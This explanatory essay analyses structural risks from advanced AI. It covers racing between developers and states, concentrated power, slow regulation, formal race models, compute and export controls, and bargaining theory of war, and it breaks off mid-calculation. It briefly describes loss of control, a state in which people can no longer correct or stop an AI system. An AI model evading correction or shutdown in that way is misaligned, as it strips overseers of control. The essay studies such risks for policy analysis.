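# Competition for resources, concentrated power and slow institutions as sources of risk from advanced AI

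## What the three dangers are and the ideas needed to judge them

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe because rivals compete for resources and to be first, because AI shifts power to whoever controls it, and because governments act more slowly than the technology changes. These dangers require neither malice nor a technical surprise. Researchers who study AI catastrophes usually start instead with a malicious person who gets hold of a powerful system, or with a system that does something its designers never intended. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a war between great powers, a permanent loss of people's ability to govern themselves, or human extinction.

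Companies competed, rulers gathered power and legislatures moved slowly long before AI existed. Anyone who claims that these conditions are sources of risk from advanced AI therefore has to explain why AI would make them more dangerous than they have been. Critics reply that competition, a clear leader or a slow legislature can sometimes make the world safer.

### The three dangers

Competition becomes dangerous when it turns into a race, a contest in which arriving first brings an advantage. The rivals may be countries or frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. A developer that spends four months testing a model gives its competitors four months to get ahead, but if it skips the tests, it may release an unsafe system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than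 100 experts, describes this trade-off and adds that governments face it too, particularly when they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Rivals also compete for the chips and electricity that AI needs. The worst outcome between countries is war, which could start, for instance, if one country expects AI to make a rival unbeatable and attacks before that happens.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of the path to AI beyond human ability, draws on the political scientist Allan Dafoe's idea that actors that adopt power-enhancing technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist them tend to lose influence or disappear. If that holds for AI, staying out of the race to develop it may not help, and competition could override rules that would otherwise slow its development.

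Power becomes concentrated when a small group can decide for everyone else without effective checks. AI could contribute by doing work that rulers have always needed other people to do, such as watching a population or running an administration. The feared outcome is permanent rule by a few, which could happen even if the technology works exactly as its operators wish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilization could fail, argues that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading AI widely is not automatically safe either, since it may be harder to monitor what many owners do with a dangerous capability.

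Slow institutions are dangerous because of regulatory lag, the delay between a change in technology and the rules that respond to it. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Lag does harm indirectly, by leaving an unsafe product on the market, or an unchecked ruler in place, for longer. It could also give companies and governments time to hand over so much work to AI that they cause loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A single unsafe system released during a race could cause loss of control much faster. Legislating quickly also has risks, because rules that lawmakers write before they have enough evidence may be useless or harmful.

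### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave this way of thinking its usual name. They objected to sorting every AI risk into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person does something unethical with a system, such as faking a politician's voice. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the faulty machine or the guilty user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also look further back, at the "structure" of the situation, meaning the surroundings and incentives that shape what people do. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

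Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize either quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

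AI and the structure around it influence each other. AI can change the structure, for example in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first attack. If AI helped one state to find its rival's submarines and missiles, even a defensively minded rival would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war might involve no AI systems. The structure can also change how people build AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly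 thinking of closing the unit.

The test for a structural cause is whether the danger would have gone away if one agent had acted differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their definition on this test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind that Dafoe co-wrote. They call a risk structural if changing one person's behavior, or one system's goals or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. They leave such risks out of their safety plan, reasoning that a developer has trouble fixing problems that may require new norms or institutions.

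The Uber crash is a mixed case by that strict test. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the pedestrian, though the next team would have faced the same pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay by Clarke and Whittlestone, deals with such cases by treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

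A more serious worry is that calling a risk "structural" may obscure who is to blame. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that negligence, where nobody wants the harm but somebody should have prevented it, covers a large space between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replies that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas the word "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. A company could exploit this by blaming "the race" for its own reckless release. But explaining a decision by the incentives behind it need not excuse anyone. Uber's engineers were under pressure, and they still made a bad decision.

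Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, look for such pressure inside organizations. They compare the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI developers face the same dynamics however capable their systems become. The comparison makes drift toward failure plausible, but it cannot show how probable it is because it leaves out organizations that came through similar pressure unharmed.

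### The same dangers in the AI Risk Repository

The three dangers have close counterparts in the largest catalog of AI risks, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 categories.

| Danger | Category in the Repository | What the category covers | Share of frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race to build and deploy AI, which makes the release of unsafe systems more likely | 21% |
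| Concentrated power | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources gather with those who own or can use powerful AI | 41% |
| Slow institutions | Governance failure | Rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI development | 27% |

The match is loose in places. The power category includes ordinary inequality as well as rule by a few, and governance failure includes unclear legal liability, which can occur even when legislatures act quickly. The percentages show how often authors mention a danger, and a rarely mentioned danger may still be large. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how one risk affects another. They also classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, but about a fifth of the risks are in a third group because their cause is ambiguous or they arise from the interaction of the two.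 The catalog is useful for checking whether a danger has been overlooked, but judging whether competition, concentrated power or slow institutions could end in catastrophe requires some ideas from economics and probability.

### Compute and externalities

Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters to all three dangers. Rivals can fight over it because it is scarce. Few organizations can afford as much as frontier models need. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They report that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past 1 billion dollars by 2027. Governments can measure compute because it is physical, and some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount.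 Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more compute each time it answers a question, which a threshold for training compute does not capture.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Suppose that releasing a model early earns a developer 1 billion dollars and causes 3 billion dollars of expected harm, but the developer would bear only 0.3 billion of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer profits from the release, so it goes ahead, and society loses 2 billion even though nobody was malicious or miscalculated. Bengio and colleagues give a real example on a smaller scale, in which someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images and the victims bear the psychological and social harm. Liability law can make developers pay for such harm, but only if a court can trace the harm to the developer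 and the developer survives to pay. In a large enough catastrophe, both conditions might fail.

### Two games with the same rivals

Externalities are a developer's effects on outsiders, while game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, describes how rivals affect each other. Suppose that developers A and B have each almost finished a new model. Each can hold back for some months of safety testing or rush the release. The numbers below show how much each developer values each result, with A's value first and 4 as the best.

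**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Rushing by both is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Formal race models develop this worry further; *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites one by Armstrong and colleagues in which competition can lead development teams to skimp on safety.

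Now suppose A and B both believe a rushed release could cause a disaster that would harm them too. Each would then value rushing alone less than joint restraint, so the 3s and 4s swap places.

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 4 is more than 3. If B rushes, A still prefers to rush, because 2 is more than 1. This game has two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint rush, and which one the rivals reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for rushing,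 so rushing is always better by 1, however much A trusts B.

The remedies differ. In an assurance game, inspections that let each developer see the other's testing may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would rush even if it were certain that B would hold back, so the remedy has to change the payoffs, for example through a fine or an enforceable treaty.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which game real rivals are playing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defense official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and that put it at a disadvantage. A player in an assurance game would say this, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted the other side to hold back.

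Both tables also assume that the rivals choose only once, at the same time. Rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for rushing, and the threat of punishment can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. The tables also leave out the public's payoffs. Two developers could settle on a testing period that suits them both and still expose everyone else to more risk than those people would accept.

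### How a small danger adds up

A race, a lopsided distribution of power or a gap in the law may last for years, so a measure of the danger has to include time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened already.

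The calculation assumes a constant rate, which may not hold, but it shows why both the rate and the length of exposure matter. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can catch up, might halve the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent. If it also doubled the dangerous period to two years, the total risk would still be about 11 percent. Real estimates of such rates are opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts put the five-year chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent without new safeguards, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.3 percent a month. A loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic.

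### AI in December 2026

The strongest public AI models in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, and agents have improved further since. AI also writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, so it has begun to speed up its own development.

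## The case that rivals trade safety for speed

People who think competition makes AI dangerous start from an externality. Each rival gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger, so it goes faster than the rivals would if they decided together.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* explains that the temptation to speed up can grow with the number of rivals when the private gain and the total harm are fixed. Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping a safety test, but skipping it causes an expected harm of 30, split equally among all the rivals, including itself. With two rivals, the developer would bear 15 of the harm, so it runs the test. With four, it would bear only 7.5, so it skips the test. If all four skip the test, each gains 10 but loses 30.

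The argument also depends on safety work taking extra time or compute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. In a race between states, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is falling behind.

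Some people inside the companies agree. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial pressure can drive companies into a "race to the bottom", which makes AI more dangerous. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Companies that only wanted their rivals slowed might say the same, but researchers can at least use formal models to check whether the argument is consistent and which assumptions it needs.

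### The leader's dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later ones build on. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

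A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each can see the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower is indifferent between the two when

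*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or complete safety if *D* is larger than *e*. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. The follower loses in both cases, but the threat that it might overtake makes the leader less careful.

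Enmity is the easiest to change of the factors that lead rivals to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They see less hope of changing how much a team gains by skimping, since the technology largely determines that.

### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or no team's, including their own. The third is plausible because a developer may know exactly how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is.

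Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit *μ*. A high *μ* means that differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
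| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Each team then thinks it has an even chance of winning. Lowering its safety by a small amount improves its odds slightly, but also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At the values in the table, the expected loss from that added danger is at least as large as the gain from better odds, even when the team is completely safe.

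When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks with safety because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can be careful. Disasters then happen mainly when all the teams are weak and one that took risks wins. When everyone's capability is public, strong teams also take risks if their rivals are close behind. With a large *μ*, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information is the most dangerous of the three cases. In the second column, public information is safer than private information because less hostile teams need only a small lead before they choose full safety.

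The number of teams also matters. When *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, two ignorant teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Extra teams also increase the danger when capabilities are public. They can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks with safety.

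One assumption does a lot of work in all this. The team with the higher score wins for certain, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck matter too. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

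*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a slightly better score no longer settles the race. It also changes how information affects safety. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.3 wins about 86 percent of the time. In less decisive races, publishing capabilities makes the race safer, mostly because states that learn they are far behind stop competing so hard. The race is still at least as safe when states know no one's capability,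 including their own, as when each knows only its own.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters. If development goes through a series of risky tests, the loser can cause a disaster before anyone wins. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both are less careful. The danger is greatest when the winner and loser contribute equally to it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles and offered no proof. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. Each example fits one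 combination of public or private information with a large or small gap, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they do not test the model. The missile example also fits loosely, because it shows a rapid weapons buildup, whereas the disaster in the model is an accident.

The danger of an AI race depends largely on how decisive it is, meaning how likely a small lead is to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. In 2023 they warned that hype about imminent human-level AI could add to the danger by persuading rivals that a small lead would be enough to win.

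### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the risk of catastrophe. Each company divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

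They also find that above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors teach, Dziuda explains that a company that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

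Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each company has enough to pursue both speed and precautions. Restricting compute could therefore reduce safety in a small industry. A company that credibly commits to going slower can persuade its rivals to slow down.

In other recent models, rivalry does not always lead companies to rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to release AI too early, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched companies that share the risk of disaster can both pause, as long as their systems have not got too far ahead of safety.

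### Gan's model of a race over time

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals choose a safety level once. In the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers choose how quickly to move through a dangerous takeoff period. This period begins when AI can fully automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field.

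At full speed, each developer uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes its models more capable, and 5 percent for safety research. The safety share stays at 5 percent in the main version, so a developer that cuts its capability research uses the freed compute to serve customers.

Progress accelerates during the period because compute doubles every six months and, by the end, the AI has made research ten times as productive as at the start. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. At full speed the period takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in about the last three months.

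The danger has two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

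A year of safety research at the baseline rate raises *S* by about 1.03, which cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Slowing down therefore lowers the hazard rate at each level of capability but prolongs exposure to it.

Gan combines the two in the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. When three developers race at full speed, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, meaning that another month of delay would lower *H* by 0.083.

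That is a good reason for the three developers as a group to slow down. Receiving their future profits a month later reduces the value of those profits by only 0.25 percent. A common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer to maximize their joint payoff, would keep slowing them until the value of a month fell to 0.25 percent.

A developer that delays alone also loses 0.25 percent through discounting, the lower value of later profits. But it falls a month behind its rivals in the contest for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. Falling a month behind costs the developer about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff, which brings the total cost of the delay to 2.75 percent.

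The externality then triples this. A developer that slows down makes all three developers safer, but it counts only its own third of that benefit. It will accept a month of delay only if the value of the month is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. In symbols, the threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Of the 8.3 percent, discounting accounts for 0.25, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. The threshold is 33 times as high as the one under a common rule.

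### What the developers do in the model

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
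| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under a common rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 5.8 percent. A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, but developers can still finish because their compute doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months. Chip factories and power stations may not be able to sustain that growth for almost six years. The fourth row, which limits the delay to 12 months, may be more realistic politically, but it gives up most of the benefit.

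The contest and the hazard that developers leave uncounted multiply each other, so neither has a single correct share of the danger. The contest's share depends on which is removed first. If the prize is made independent of speed first, the risk falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91 percent. If each developer first has to count all of the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the 69 points. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

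In Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder, because each takes into account a smaller share of the shared danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although their model has companies splitting a fixed pool of resources, while Gan's developers each bring their own compute. Gan's main results also assume that a new developer's presence adds no danger in itself. If each developer's systems do carry a fixed danger of their own, research shares can fall as developers join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five developers.

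One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers slows to the 0.06 percent share, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a commitment by one company. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and by speeding up if it is comparatively small.

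Requiring more safety research also leaves a high risk of catastrophe if developers keep racing. If every developer has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. More safety work makes each additional month of delay less valuable, so developers use part of the safety gain to move faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

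Open publication does better. If every developer published its capability findings at once, each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so nobody could get ahead. Each would then take into account all the danger its research adds, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information, because in their model a developer learns how strong its rival is but stays just as far behind, while in Gan's model it receives the rival's discoveries. Real publication would fall short of this ideal, since findings might come out late, companies might keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

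### How much the results depend on their inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent are scenario inputs that Gan takes, along with the number of companies, from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast the takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make such AI safe.

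Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and then works out how strong the contest has to be to make them choose that share. The model therefore cannot show that companies will race this fast, but it does show how much a common rule would slow them if they did.

Assuming a lower danger does not change the direction of the result, but it makes the contest less important. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average. Below about 11.8 percent, Gan cannot fit the model, because discounting and the externality alone would push developers past the 50 percent research share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys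 do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the matching number for the model should be higher.

The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, since no strength of contest then makes 50 percent a stable choice. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each month spent at a given level of capability is more dangerous, and developers have more reason to hurry through. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

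The case for slowing down depends most on how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan sets this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is again the AI Futures Project's example, but the group gave it for a system in which outside assessors limit each company's risk, and Gan assumes it also applies to a pause. If safety research worked three quarters as fast, racing developers would go to the 95 percent limit and face an 89 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

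## The case that scarce resources and shifting power lead to conflict

In the race models, rivals endanger each other by being careless. They could also harm each other on purpose, by cutting off a rival's chips, sabotaging its data centers or going to war. People who expect such conflict point out that the resources AI needs are scarce, and that whoever gets enough of them may become much stronger than everyone else. Scarcity has so far caused bidding wars and trade disputes. A sudden shift in power could do far more harm, because it can make a country prefer war to any deal it could trust its rival to keep.

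### Chips and electricity

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, a rise of almost 16 percent a year. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment slow this growth. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory, so a shortage of either packaging or memory can delay AI chips even when factories make enough processors.

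The IEA's outlook includes 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) compares this to adding another Great Britain to the world's grids. If all the sites ran continuously, they would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as every data center in the world used in 2025. Developers will not build everything they have planned. In June 2026, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney carried a report that almost half of the American data center projects planned for the year faced delay or cancellation, partly because transformers, power supplies and batteries were scarce (*IEA Warns of a Sharp Rise in Electricity Demand*, 2026).

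Data center developers care more about getting electricity soon than about getting it cheaply. For *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) built a financial model of data centers with their colleague Teddy Tawil. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. A company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American electricity price to start a year earlier. This gives developers a strong reason to outbid other customers or jump the queue for a grid connection. But a developer that loses in Virginia can build its own power plant or move to another country, neither of which requires military force.

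### Export controls

A government can keep chips from another country more easily than it can keep electricity from it. The United States has restricted what Chinese companies can buy since October 2022, and the restrictions have expanded by "fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China but considers applications to sell some older ones. By May 11, 2026, it had approved the sale of 879,868 of these older chips, Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD model, to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Approval does not mean that a sale was completed, and in November Nvidia said that it had made only limited shipments and had stopped them, according to an Associated Press story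 in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centers outside China. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about the processing power of 760 H200 chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's supply. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of diversion to China.

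China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In August 2026, China responded to a separate set of American restrictions by tightening controls on exports of drone components to the United States and opening a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Both governments also have reasons to limit the dispute. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

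### Why rivals usually prefer a bargain

A shortage gives rivals something to fight over, but it does not explain why they would fight instead of agreeing on a split. The political scientist James Fearon made this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose that countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, that A would win a war with a probability of 80 percent, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both countries better off than war would, because it avoids the combined loss of 0.2.

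Fearon then asks why countries sometimes fail to agree on such a split. One reason is that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and gains by exaggerating it, so both may expect to win. AI could make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that experts often misjudge what it can do. A country might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its defenses.

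A bargain can also fail because a side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. This is a commitment problem, and better information does not solve it. Chips and electricity are easy to divide, which should make them easy to bargain over, but a sale of chips also affects the next bargain because a country that buys a million of them may be harder to resist a year later. This helps explain why the United States refuses some chip sales that would profit both sides.

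### How a shift in power breaks the bargain

Another political scientist, Robert Powell, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly. A two-period example shows how. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and the countries value the second period at 0.95 of the first. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both, and each side again pays a cost of 0.1. Country A would win a war now with a probability of 80 percent, so fighting now is worth

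0.8 × (1 + 0.95) − 0.1 = 1.46.

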